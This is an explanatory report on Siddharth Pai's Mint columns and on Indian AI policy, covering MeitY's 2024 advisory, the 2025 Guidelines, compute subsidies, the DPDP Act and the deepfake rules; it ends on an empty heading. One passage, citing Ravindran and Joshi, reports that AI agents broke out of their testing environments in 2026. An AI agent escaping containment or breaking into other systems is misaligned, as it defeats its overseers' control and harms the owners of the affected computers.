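# Siddharth Pai's Mint columns on how India regulates artificial intelligence

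## Who is Siddharth Pai, and what does a reader need to know about Indian AI policy?

Siddharth Pai is an Indian technology investor who writes opinion columns for Mint, a business daily. He worked for many years in technology consulting and outsourcing before he co-founded Siana Capital, which manages venture funds. India, where he invests, has no dedicated law on artificial intelligence. Its government relies on older laws, guidelines and voluntary measures, an approach usually called light-touch regulation. It also spends public money on computing power for AI developers. An investor in Pai's position stands to gain or lose from both policies.

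### Career and financial interests

*Siddharth Pai*, a biography from his publisher, Penguin, lists senior executive posts at IBM and KPMG Consulting (later BearingPoint) in the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific. He then became partner and president of the Asia-Pacific business of TPI/ISG, which advises companies on what technology work to outsource and on what terms. He moved to Asia in 2002 after working in the United States and Europe. He holds a commerce degree from Bangalore University and master's degrees in finance and applied economics from the University of Rochester.

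Pai has spent a long time on the commercial side of the technology industry. Penguin credits him with advising on and completing transactions worth over $20 billion, while Siana's website credits him with negotiating contracts worth over $80 billion. The two figures may measure different things, since not all negotiated contracts close, but neither biography explains how its figure was calculated. He has also written a book for general readers, *Techproof Me*, which Penguin (2022) presents as a guide to staying relevant through technological disruption, with AI among its themes.

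Siana invests in "deep tech", meaning companies whose products rest on scientific or engineering advances. Its stated fields include biotechnology, farming, financial technology, business software and virtual reality. It typically invests $1 million to $3 million in a company at series A or series B, the first large funding rounds after seed money. By then the company should have a product that customers want, and Siana aims to sell its stake at a profit once the business has grown. An investor directory, VCDir's *Siana Capital Management*, lists six holdings, including the health-benefits company ekincare, the drug developer Zumutor Biologics and Metadome.ai, which makes 3D and augmented-reality software. None of the six is known for training large general-purpose AI models.

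Regulation affects such a portfolio mainly through time and fixed costs. A company that needs official permission to release a product must keep paying salaries while it waits, and one funded by a $2 million round can't wait as long as Google can. A legal team also takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Public subsidies, by contrast, help investors' money last longer. The government's Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that start-ups building Indian AI models get subsidised compute, the processing power needed to train and run them, with support for up to 25% of the cost.

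An investor like Pai has reason to favour light rules and generous public funding, so his arguments deserve closer scrutiny where they lead to either. But he may not always write for his portfolio, and light rules may not always suit it. A health company that handles employees' medical records, for example, may gain from clear data rules if they reassure its customers. Investors also have mixed incentives on large technology companies, because a big company may be a start-up's supplier and competitor, and may one day buy it at a profit to them. In a note under his 2019 column, Mint identifies Pai as the founder of a venture fund manager focused on technology, but it does not list the companies in which the fund holds stakes.

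### The column and his general outlook

Everything that follows about Pai's outlook is based on one column, *A Finnish prison experiment and an ethical question*, which Mint published on 1 April 2019. The full text is on the website of Singapore Management University, where one of the professors he cites works. Pai says in the column that he had already written about Finland's basic-income experiment, so this is one of several pieces and a poor sample of his work. It also predates ChatGPT and every recent Indian measure relevant here, including the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) and the IndiaAI Mission, a programme approved in March 2024 to fund compute, data, skills and start-ups. A non-exhaustive search found no columns by Pai on Indian AI policy.

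The column concerns two Finnish responses to AI. One was a pilot of universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. From January 2017 Finland paid it to 2,000 unemployed people, who kept the money if they took odd jobs. Pai objects that taxpayers must fund any such scheme and that it weakens the incentive to look for work. He cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that Finland would have to raise income tax by nearly 30% to fund one. The other response was to put prisoners to work on AI. Vainu, a Finnish start-up, was building a database of companies from hundreds of thousands of business articles, and needed people to label the articles so that its software could learn from the labels. A firm elsewhere could send such work to India or Sri Lanka, or to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Vainu needed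 people who could read Finnish, and found them in two prisons, in Helsinki and Turku. Pai took the facts from a report in The Verge, an American technology news site.

Part of Pai's case against basic income is flawed. He describes the comparison group as 137,000 employed Finns, but the experiment compared recipients with other unemployed people on benefits. Only the latter comparison can show whether the payment discourages work. The final evaluation, in 2020, did not find the effect he expected. Recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group over the year measured, though Finland tightened its ordinary unemployment benefit during that year, which makes the result harder to interpret. Pai could not have known this when he wrote in April 2019, but he had stated as fact that every dole discourages work.

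The column's concern about AI is its effect on work and pay; it does not discuss misinformation, privacy or loss of control over AI systems. Pai thinks governments are confused about the jobs that AI may destroy. He rejects the remedy that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg favoured but offers no alternative. He also discusses the people whose labour AI depends on. Vainu presented the prison scheme as training in useful skills, while its critics saw prisoners working for very low wages, and Pai plainly sympathises with the critics. He ends by predicting that if feeding AI is already exploitative, the algorithms will be more so "once finally in place". The inference is weak, because how well a company pays the people who label its data does not determine whether its product is harmful, and Pai sets the ethical questions aside as beyond the column's scope.

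Pai says little about large technology companies in the column. He calls Amazon's Mechanical Turk "no great paymaster" and cites research by Kotaro Hara and colleagues that put median earnings there at around $2 an hour, against a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. This criticism of one Amazon service is too little to support a theory of corporate power. Perhaps more telling, he criticises a start-up at length for seeking cheap labour. At least in this instance, his work as a venture investor did not stop him from criticising the kind of business such investors back. He describes India as a place where people do such work at low cost, and does not mention its government.

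Readers could easily mistake other people's opinions for Siddharth Pai's. Siddarth Pai, spelled without the first "h", is a different investor. Inc42's *Siddarth Pai* identifies him as a founding partner of 3one4 Capital who also helps argue start-ups' case to government. Nitin Pai, another Mint columnist, suspected the big AI companies of seeking regulation to shut out new entrants in *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority* (2023). In Mint's *The Report on AI Regulation*, Rahul Matthan approved of the light-touch supervision in the ministry's report but thought that the report leaned too heavily on principles from richer countries. Neither argument is evidence of what Siddharth Pai thinks, even though a start-up investor might plausibly make either one.

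### How the ministry regulates AI without an AI law

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, is the central body in Indian AI policy. It is a government department under a cabinet minister, not an independent regulator. It administers the Information Technology Act 2000, the main statute on online services, and writes the detailed rules under it. MeitY also promotes the industry. When the business magazine Outlook Business interviewed Abhishek Singh for *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man's Life Just Like UPI*, he was both a senior official at the ministry and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission. A start-up may therefore depend on MeitY for cheap compute while also answering to it for its conduct, which gives founders and their investors a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

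MeitY's documents differ a good deal in legal force. Statutes, which Parliament passes, have the most force and can create new duties, offences and penalties. Even so, a statute may not take effect until the government brings it into force. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, but Mint's unsigned opinion piece *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) still described it as unimplemented in November 2025.

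The next instrument is a rule, which the ministry writes under a power granted by a statute, publishes in the official gazette and lays before Parliament, which can change or annul it. A rule is as binding as the statute, but only if it stays within the power the statute grants. In 2023 MeitY amended its rules so that a government fact-checking unit could flag online content about the central government's business as false. Platforms that left such content up risked losing a legal protection. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the amendment, and in September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck it down, holding that it violated constitutional rights and went beyond the Act.

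An advisory is a letter in which the ministry tells companies how it interprets existing law and what it would like them to do. Parliament does not see it, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. This was true of the March 2024 advisory, which asked platforms to get permission before releasing under-tested AI models. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are not binding either. Companies still take advisories seriously, mainly because of safe harbour.

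Safe harbour protects intermediaries, which in Indian law are services that store or pass on other people's content, such as social networks, web hosts, online marketplaces and search engines. The protection was still weak in December 2004, when police arrested Avnish Bajaj, the head of the auction site Baazee.com, after a user had listed an obscene video clip for sale there. Parliament later rewrote section 79 of the Information Technology Act so that an intermediary is not liable for what its users post if it meets certain conditions. It must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the content. It must also take due care and follow the government's guidelines, and it loses the protection if it learns of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly. The Supreme Court narrowed that last condition in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), ruling that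 an intermediary has to remove material only after a court order or a government notification, so a complaint from a member of the public is not enough.

MeitY has leverage because it writes the guidelines that safe harbour depends on. Its Intermediary Rules of 2021 set out what due care involves, and a platform that breaks them can lose that protection. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also appoint a compliance officer who lives in the country and can be prosecuted personally if the company fails in its duties. Twitter was slow to appoint the required officers, and in July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost safe harbour. Twitter had made the appointments by August.

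A platform that loses safe harbour is liable only if someone brings a case and shows that it broke some other law, such as one on defamation or obscenity. A court also decides whether the protection applied. But for a service with hundreds of millions of posts, the prospect of answering for any of them is alarming enough that an advisory can work without being binding. MeitY need only suggest that a company that disregards it may be falling short of due care. In principle, the company has a good reply, because the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, and an advisory letter doesn't qualify. To use that reply, it would have to go to court against the ministry that regulates it, with its protection in doubt until the judgment. A large platform can afford to do this but may still prefer to comply, and a start-up on Series A money would hardly consider it.

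Generative AI fits badly into this scheme. Section 79 protects a company from liability for content that comes from someone else, and it is hard to say whether a chatbot's defamatory paragraph does. The user supplied a prompt, but the company's model composed the text. The developer could argue that its system is a tool and that the user is the real author. However, a service that generates an answer seems to select or alter the content, which the section forbids. If so, chatbot developers never had safe harbour for their output, and MeitY cannot threaten to take it away. They would instead face ordinary liability for what their models produce. The old scheme still works for a social network that hosts AI-made images posted by its users.

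Parliament could settle the matter with a new law, and the government has become more open to one. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that officials have signalled a possible shift towards AI-specific legislation. Jain and Tiwari (2026), who want a comprehensive law with protections for workers, wrote in *India's AI Reckoning* in August that India was at last acknowledging the need to regulate.

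## What does Pai make of light-touch regulation and the March 2024 advisory?

No column has turned up in which Pai discusses light-touch regulation, the March 2024 advisory or the government's move towards an AI law in 2026, so his opinion of them is unknown. The government ruled out an AI law in April 2023. For two weeks in March 2024, MeitY asked companies to get its permission before releasing certain AI models. In October 2026, the IT minister said the time for regulation had come.

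### The policy before the advisory

The ministry told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI or planning to regulate the technology's growth. The government hoped that an open environment would help make India a world leader in AI. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) begin their account of the policy around this time.

The position shifted within two months, when MeitY began to talk of preventing harm to users by regulating AI according to its risks. Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a swing between extremes. He thinks the government should still hold off, because a comprehensive law would soon be out of date.

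Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, sounded less patient by November, though the government still had no bill. At the signing of the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, he said that letting innovation get ahead of regulation had exposed people to "toxicity and misinformation" (quoted in ECIPE's *AI and India's National Interest*).

### The Gemini dispute and the text of 1 March

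In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. It was more cautious when asked the same about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Screenshots spread on X, where Chandrasekhar wrote that the answer about Modi broke the Intermediary Rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had moved quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar replied that an unreliable product still had to obey the law.

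MeitY issued its advisory on 1 March, about a week later and seven weeks before voting began in a general election. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, a note by the law firm JSA, links it to the Gemini row and to a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes. The March advisory focused on AI models that are "under-testing" or "unreliable", and the word "unreliable" may well come from Google's excuse.

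Anyone who wanted to offer such a model to Indian users needed the government's explicit permission. They also had to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and the ministry suggested warning users through a consent pop-up. AI on any intermediary or platform was not to show bias or discrimination, threaten the integrity of elections, or let users share unlawful content. Tools that could make deepfakes had to mark their output so that it could be traced to its first creator. Companies had 15 days to report to the ministry on what they had done. The advisory warned of penal consequences for those that ignored it, although *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, a short news item, points out that it was nonbinding.

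A company that wanted to comply would have struggled. Every large language model makes mistakes, so on a literal reading "unreliable" covered all of them. The text did not name an office to apply to, a test to pass or a deadline for the ministry's answer. The Quint objected that without published criteria, officials could play favourites or take bribes. It also worried about the election, since a ministry that approves chatbots could influence what they tell voters about the government. That worry was reasonable, because the advisory followed a chatbot's unflattering answer about the prime minister.

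### Two weeks of clarification

Founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the media-law site IPRMENTLAW.

Chandrasekhar responded on X on 4 March. According to King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024), he first wrote that the advisory was aimed only at significant platforms and did not apply to start-ups. In a second post, he reminded platforms that they could lose safe harbour and face criminal liability for unlawful content, and suggested that they could reduce the risk by seeking permission first.

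Neither post made clear which platforms were significant, as The Morning Context pointed out the same day in *Amid backlash, govt says AI advisory won't apply to startups* (2024). The Intermediary Rules set a threshold for large social networks, but the advisory did not refer to it.

The offer of protection was even weaker, because nothing in the Information Technology Act makes MeitY's approval of a chatbot a defence in court. Companies would have accepted a delay in return for protection that MeitY had no clear power to give.

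On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text. According to a comparison by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, the new version dropped the permission requirement and the report to the ministry but kept most of the rest. Companies still had to label under-tested models, and the clauses on bias and elections remained. ELP (2024), another law firm, reads the new text as still making platforms responsible for stopping users from sharing unlawful content through AI.

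Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility, which is generous. MeitY corrected itself quickly, but the faults were obvious enough that a few days' consultation with companies would have exposed them. For much of those two weeks, companies had to work out their obligations from a minister's social media posts.

### One start-up under both texts

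Suppose a start-up, of the size that Siana funds, has raised $2 million and spends $100,000 a month. It has adapted another company's open model into a Marathi chatbot that answers farmers' questions about crop insurance. In the start-up's own tests, one answer in ten is wrong. The founders want to release the chatbot to a few thousand farmers to find out where it fails.

Under the 1 March text, this chatbot is plainly under-tested. It's doubtful whether the company is an intermediary, but the advisory also covers "platforms", so a careful lawyer tells the founders to apply. They don't know where to send the application or what error rate would be acceptable. A three-month wait for an answer costs them $300,000, or 15% of the money they have raised. They also can't do the testing the chatbot still needs, because that requires real users.

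Chandrasekhar's post of 4 March appears to exempt the founders. But they had planned to reach farmers through WhatsApp, a large platform by any definition, which may decide that it needs permission for the chatbots it carries. The 15 March text removes this problem. The founders add a notice that answers may be wrong, put up a pop-up and release the chatbot the same afternoon.

The farmers gain much less from the change than the founders do. Under the first version, an official might at least have looked at the chatbot, though it's hard to know what the official would have checked. Under the second, a farmer gets a warning. If the chatbot gives her the wrong date and she misses a deadline, the warning may help the company more than it helps her, since the company can say it told her not to rely on the answer.

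### The case against permission rules

Critics of the advisory argued that permission rules shut out small firms. If properly drafted, the exemption for start-ups would have met much of this complaint. But it would also have made the rule depend on the company's size rather than the product's danger, even though a five-person firm's chatbot for medicine doses can do more damage than a large company's tool for writing poems.

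China's experience suggests that the complaint is too strong as a general claim. Since August 2023, China has required developers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register. Regulators had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. Chinese developers know what to file and where, whereas Indian developers did not in March 2024. But the Chinese system also screens for political content, which supports The Quint's worry about what governments do with such a power.

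The objection that the advisory lacked a legal basis is harder to answer. The Information Technology Act does not create a licensing system for AI models. If the ministry had issued a formal rule instead, a court might still have struck it down for going beyond the Act, as one did with the fact-checking rule later that year. Parliament would have had to pass a new law to make a permission requirement legally secure, and the government had said in 2023 that it did not want one.

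### The AI Governance Guidelines

After the advisory, MeitY went back to voluntary measures. In January 2025 it published a draft report by a subcommittee of experts and officials. The report recommended voluntary commitments by companies, a database of AI incidents, and a committee to coordinate the ministries and regulators that share responsibility for AI.

The final AI Governance Guidelines came out in November 2025 and kept to this approach. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They propose a group of senior officials to coordinate policy and an expert panel to advise it, and they find no need for a separate AI law at the current level of risk. A legal paper, *human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026), lists the statutes the Guidelines rely on instead, including the Information Technology Act, the DPDP Act, the criminal code of 2023 and intellectual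 property law. The paper argues that MeitY, wishing to promote innovation, left some AI risks without a remedy.

AI companies still face binding rules under light-touch regulation. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) takes 21 pages to list the measures and policies of MeitY, the competition authority, the central bank and other bodies. Since 2025, for example, the securities regulator has held the firms it supervises responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, including tools bought from others. A stockbroker's customers therefore have more protection from bad AI than customers of most other businesses.

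Existing law works reasonably well when the harm is visible and a person is responsible. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud, whatever tool they use. But the law works badly when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan, a use of AI that The Tribune's *Can Indian laws tame AI before it governs us?* raises concerns about.

A screening program might reject a woman's job application because her surname suggests a low caste, and she probably wouldn't know that a program was involved. India has no general law against discrimination by private employers, and the DPDP Act does not give her a right to an explanation. The Act is also taking effect in three phases and will not be fully in force until May 2027, according to *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* (Kazia and Kittane, 2026). The program's maker may have voluntarily committed to fairness,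 but the woman could not enforce that commitment.

Voluntary rules do leave people in her position unprotected, as critics say. Mehra argues that an AI law would soon be out of date. That is true of rules written for particular kinds of model, but not of a duty to tell people that software made a decision about them, which would have been useful ten years ago and would be useful now. Delay does harm too. Kumar (2024), in *Regulation.ai@India*, notes that India took nearly five years longer than the European Union to get a data protection law, and argues that it should not be as slow with AI.

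Mint's unsigned piece of November 2025 proposed using how well the Guidelines worked to decide whether India needed a dedicated law. This test is sensible in principle, but companies have little reason to report their own failures under a voluntary scheme, so the government might never have learned whether the Guidelines were working.

### The move towards a law in 2026

The government began to change its mind before anyone could run that test. In March 2026, Kazia and Kittane wrote that the government did not foresee a standalone AI law. By June, Nadkarni reports, officials were hinting at one.

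Events abroad seem to have mattered more than any failure of the Guidelines. Jain and Tiwari point to American restrictions on advanced AI models, which raised the question of how far India can depend on foreign systems. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, cite a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments. They want independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access. Their article carries some weight because B. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines. The risk they describe is also very different from the one behind the March 2024 advisory, because labelling an agent as possibly unreliable does not stop it from breaking into another company's computers.

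On 8 October 2026 the minister said the time for regulation had come and promised a consultation paper within a month. Some business leaders were also asking for rules. Sunil Mittal, the chairman of Bharti Airtel, said it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026). Nitin Pai's suspicion that big AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors applies less easily to Mittal, whose main business is telecoms.

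Mittal wants a global framework like the one for aviation, in which authorities certify a type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Whether or not he intends it, a similar system for AI would bring back the permission requirement that MeitY dropped in March 2024, this time with published tests and a proper procedure. Small firms would have the same reasons to fear the delay.

Pattanaik (2026) offers a less drastic model in *From Guidelines to Law*. He would borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous uses, and learn from Europe's difficulties in applying it. He would also hold the state to the same standard as business. The crop-insurance chatbot might then face modest duties and the job-screening program heavy ones, whatever the size of the companies that made them. This would deal with the main fault of the start-up exemption,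 though a small firm with a high-risk product would still have to pay for compliance.

The consultation paper is delayed. Until Parliament passes a law, companies still work under the Guidelines, the older statutes, and binding rules on labelling deepfakes that took effect in February 2026.

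## What does Pai say about public computing power, data protection and deepfakes?

No column has turned up in which Pai discusses the IndiaAI Mission, the DPDP Act or deepfakes, so his recommendations on them are unknown. The nearest is *High-tech help* (Pai, 2026), an April Mint column on how many AI models a person needs. Pai argues that a small set of leading systems handles most everyday tasks well and that they often differ little in daily use. He therefore treats the common advice to keep two or three models as a rule of thumb at best. Each extra model brings another subscription and more quirks to learn, and he thinks most people care more about convenience than having the best tool for each job.

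Pai's point about habit concerns consumers, but it also matters for India's AI spending because the government is helping Indian companies train new models. If he is right, a model that is slightly better in Tamil may still fail to win over people who already use ChatGPT, unless it is cheaper or comes inside an app they already have.

### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies compute

The cabinet gave the IndiaAI Mission Rs 10,372 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) converts to about $1.3 billion. Computing power is central to the programme (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) and gets about Rs 4,563 crore, or 44% of the money. Skills get about Rs 883 crore and datasets about Rs 200 crore.

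Private companies offer GPUs through an official portal, and start-ups and academics apply to rent them. Mint reported in early 2025 that officials appointed by MeitY would vet applicants on merit. An approved user pays part of the hourly price and the state pays the rest. Because the government does not buy the GPUs itself, it avoids the risk of owning chips that soon go out of date, but the scheme also lets officials decide which start-ups get the discount.

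The first target was 10,000 GPUs, and providers had offered 18,693 by early 2025. The Press Information Bureau put that at nearly nine times the capacity of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. The comparison makes India look stronger than it is, because DeepSeek ran about 2,000 chips together to train one model, while several companies own India's chips and many users share them. The pool passed 34,000 in May 2025. NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a government release, puts it at more than 38,000, and the latest count, from February 2026, is about 40,000. The government aims to reach 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to Arssh Kumar in *GPUs are not interchangeable in the way the public conversation suggests*.

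According to Kumar, a start-up pays Rs 67 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. Running 1,000 of them for 30 days takes 720,000 GPU-hours and would cost the start-up Rs 4.8 crore, or roughly half a million dollars. At the $2 to $4 an hour that Kumar quotes for Amazon's cloud service, the same job would cost between $1.4 million and $2.9 million. Anantam IAS's *IndiaAI Mission Crosses 38,000 GPUs, Targets a Sovereign LLM* gives a subsidised rate of about Rs 65, which would lower the start-up's bill to Rs 4.7 crore.

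DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. At Rs 67 an hour, a run of that size would cost an Indian company about Rs 19 crore, excluding salaries and failed experiments. V3 is now an old model, but the price of chips alone would not stop a well-funded Indian company from training something similar.

How much the state pays is less clear. Kumar says it covers about 40% of the bill, and all of it for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau gave a different figure, up to 25% for start-ups building Indian models, which may refer to another part of the scheme. If 40% is right, the full price is about Rs 112 per GPU-hour, of which the state pays Rs 45. Running 40,000 GPUs all year would then cost the state about Rs 1,570 crore, and the compute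 budget would last just under three years, or 14 months with 100,000 GPUs.

The government is spending far below that rate because most of the pool has been idle. Only about 15,000 of the 40,000 GPUs were in use in February 2026, the latest month for which a figure was found.

### Chips, or people and data?

Supporters of public compute worry about depending on foreign companies. Shaikh (2025), in *Why India Wants Sovereign AI Assets*, gives the example of Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, which lost access to Microsoft's services when the company withdrew them in July 2025. In Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, draws a comparison with colonial rule, when India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. He says India now exports data and imports intelligence,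 and could become a "digital colony".

Raghavan has an interest in the matter, since the Mission chose Sarvam as one of the companies to build an Indian foundation model. The Nayara case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Nayara lost email and office software, which a subsidised GPU would not have replaced. The GPUs do not end India's dependence on foreign suppliers either. Most of them come from Nvidia, an American company, and Kumar argues that its advantage lies outside the hardware. Developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running its chips, and moving those programs to another maker's chips takes time and money. Shaikh reports that even some of the start-ups chosen for the Mission were adapting Google's open model Gemma.

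However, cheap compute can help with projects that foreign companies neglect. A university group that wants to train a speech model for Santali, a language with several million speakers, has little to offer an investor, but it can afford to try at Rs 67 an hour. This is a better argument for the subsidy than national independence, and it would justify a much smaller programme.

Critics would rather spend the money elsewhere. Moneycontrol's *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure* calls public compute a poor use of public funds, since the state should pay for what private companies don't usually provide. Companies already rent out GPUs, but few will pay to record thousands of hours of Santali speech that a competitor could then use. Mukherjee (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, agrees with Raghavan that India should own basic AI technology, but wants to get there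 through massive support for research universities and institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper also argues for talent, data and research.

The February figure supports the critics' view. If a shortage of chips had been holding Indian developers back, they would have rushed to rent the other 25,000. Sachdeva (2026) argues in *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption* that the country's difficulty is putting AI resources to use. In *India's AI compute race*, industry experts told Singh (2026) that closing the gap with leading countries would take much more than access to hardware. But the chips may instead have gone unrented because officials are slow to approve applicants, or because providers listed chips that they had not yet installed. MeitY could settle the question by publishing how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it turns down.

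BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* raises the separate problem that 38,000 GPUs are very few beside what the largest technology companies own. India can't match the scale of companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, but it could still train smaller models for its own languages. For that it needs good text and speech data more than another 60,000 GPUs. On these figures the Mission has its priorities the wrong way round, because it puts more than twenty rupees into compute for every rupee it spends on datasets.

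Raghavan would presumably answer Pai's point about habit as he does in the Business Today headline, by saying that India's enthusiasm for ChatGPT is no measure of success. That is fair if the purpose is to have Indian engineers who know how to build such systems, but less convincing if it is to stop sending data abroad, because that requires people to switch.

### What the DPDP Act requires of AI developers

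Much of the data that Indian developers want is about people. Under the DPDP Act, a company usually needs a person's consent to process their personal data, after a notice that explains what it will collect and why. The Act lists "certain legitimate uses" that don't need consent, such as medical emergencies and state benefits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* explains that this reliance on consent may make training harder. Unlike European law, the Act doesn't let a company argue that its legitimate interests outweigh a person's privacy.

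Companies must also protect the data, correct or erase it on request, and report breaches. They need a parent's verifiable consent for anyone under 18. The largest fine, Rs 250 crore, is for failing to take reasonable security measures.

Few of these duties are in force yet. MeitY published the detailed rules in November 2025 and brought some of the Act into force at once. That first phase created the Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose fines. It also changed the Right to Information Act so that officials can more easily withhold personal information. The second phase, due a year later, covers consent managers, registered services through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. According to Kazia and Kittane, the rules on notice, consent, security and erasure take effect last, in May 2027. Until then, companies mainly have to follow a more limited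 set of rules from 2011 on sensitive data.

Suppose a clinic's app holds 50,000 patients' messages and its owner wants to train a symptom checker on them. After May 2027 the owner will have to ask the patients for consent, because they wrote to get treatment, not to train a model. Many won't reply. ORF, a think tank in Delhi, warns that asking for consent case by case will shrink the supply of training data, and doubts whether it can work for the vast datasets used to train large language models. If a patient withdraws her consent after the training is done, the owner can delete her messages from the database but has no cheap and reliable way to remove what the model has learned from them.

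Developers who train on public web pages are in a much easier position. Under section 3(c)(ii), the Act does not apply to personal data that the person it concerns made public, or that someone else published under a legal duty. The Act's example is a woman who blogs her views on social media. A developer can copy her posts to train a chatbot without getting her consent or notifying her.

The exemption is narrower than it appears because it depends on who published the data. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* describes a research collective that wanted to build a multilingual model to answer questions about parliamentary debates. Its sources included official transcripts, old broadcasts and recorded lectures. A lecture that the speaker put online is clearly exempt. If a student filmed the same lecture and posted it without asking, the exemption probably doesn't apply, because the speaker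 did not make it public. The collective could check who posted each of 200 lectures, but a company that copies two billion web pages would have to guess.

A second exemption, in section 17(2)(b), covers research, archiving and statistics. It applies only if the researcher follows set standards and does not use the data to make decisions about individuals. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026), in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, look at projects that mix public data with other data and argue that the two exemptions together do not give blanket permission to train AI. Their reading fits the text. For example, a university may use the research exemption to study how people write about debt, but a lender could not use it to score the same people for loans.

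The government can also exempt classes of company, including start-ups, from some duties, such as giving notice and erasing data that is no longer needed. If the government used this power, an investor like Pai would benefit, and people whose data start-ups hold would lose some protection.

LiveLaw's *Consent That Was Never Asked* objects to the public-data exemption itself, because a person who posts something accepts that others may read it but does not necessarily agree to its use in training. European regulators took this view in July 2026, when the European Data Protection Board confirmed that the EU's privacy law applies in full to scraping personal data for generative AI. The best reply is that nobody can ask hundreds of millions of people for permission, so a strict rule may leave Indian developers with less data while foreign models trained elsewhere remain on sale in India. The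 Act covers foreign companies that process data to offer goods or services to people in India, but it would be hard to prove what a company in California did with an Indian blog in 2022.

As a compromise, Parliament could keep the exemption but exclude sensitive matters such as health and caste from it, and let people opt out of AI training. Developers would still have most of the public web, and a woman who wrote about her miscarriage on a public forum ten years ago would have some way to object.

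### From deepfake advisories to binding rules

The DPDP Act does little about deepfakes. Tech Law Forum points out that the Act does not require platforms to detect, label or remove them, so MeitY has relied on its rules for intermediaries.

In November 2023 a video spread online of a woman entering a lift, with her face replaced by that of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. On 7 November MeitY sent platforms an advisory reminding them to remove such material within 36 hours of a report. Aulakh and Das (2023) report in *Deepfake norms target creators, social media* that later that month MeitY was planning a regulation that could bring fines for both the makers of deepfakes and the platforms that spread them. Officials and companies were to agree on steps within ten days.

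Binding rules took more than two years. According to The Wire's *India Needs a Law to Govern Generative AI*, a second advisory, on 26 December 2023, seemed to call for platforms to look for deepfakes, mark them and report violations to the police. In February 2024 a member of the upper house asked whether the government would regulate deepfakes. Chandrasekhar's reply, in MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), began with the general aim of an "Open, Safe & Trusted and Accountable" internet. The March 2024 advisory repeated the call for labels.

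MeitY finally proposed binding rules on 22 October 2025, a day before Mint's *Deepfake menace* (2025) cautiously welcomed them. The draft required a visible label covering at least 10% of an image or video, or a spoken label during the first 10% of an audio clip. Large social networks would have to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and check the answers. NLIU's *India's Deepfake Dilemma* (2026) records a 6 November deadline for comments, which gave the public about two weeks to respond.

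The final rules came out on 10 February 2026 and took effect ten days later. They cover audio, images and video that depict a person or event and could be taken for real. MeitY dropped the 10% requirement, so a label need only be prominent. It also exempted routine editing such as colour correction. Services that create synthetic content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that identifies the service. Nobody may remove the label or the data. Large social networks must still collect users' declarations and check them with technical tools.

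MeitY also cut the time platforms have to remove content, from 36 hours to three after a court or government order, and from 24 hours to two after a complaint about intimate images or impersonation. These limits apply to all unlawful content, whether or not it is AI-generated.

### Do the rules catch the right people?

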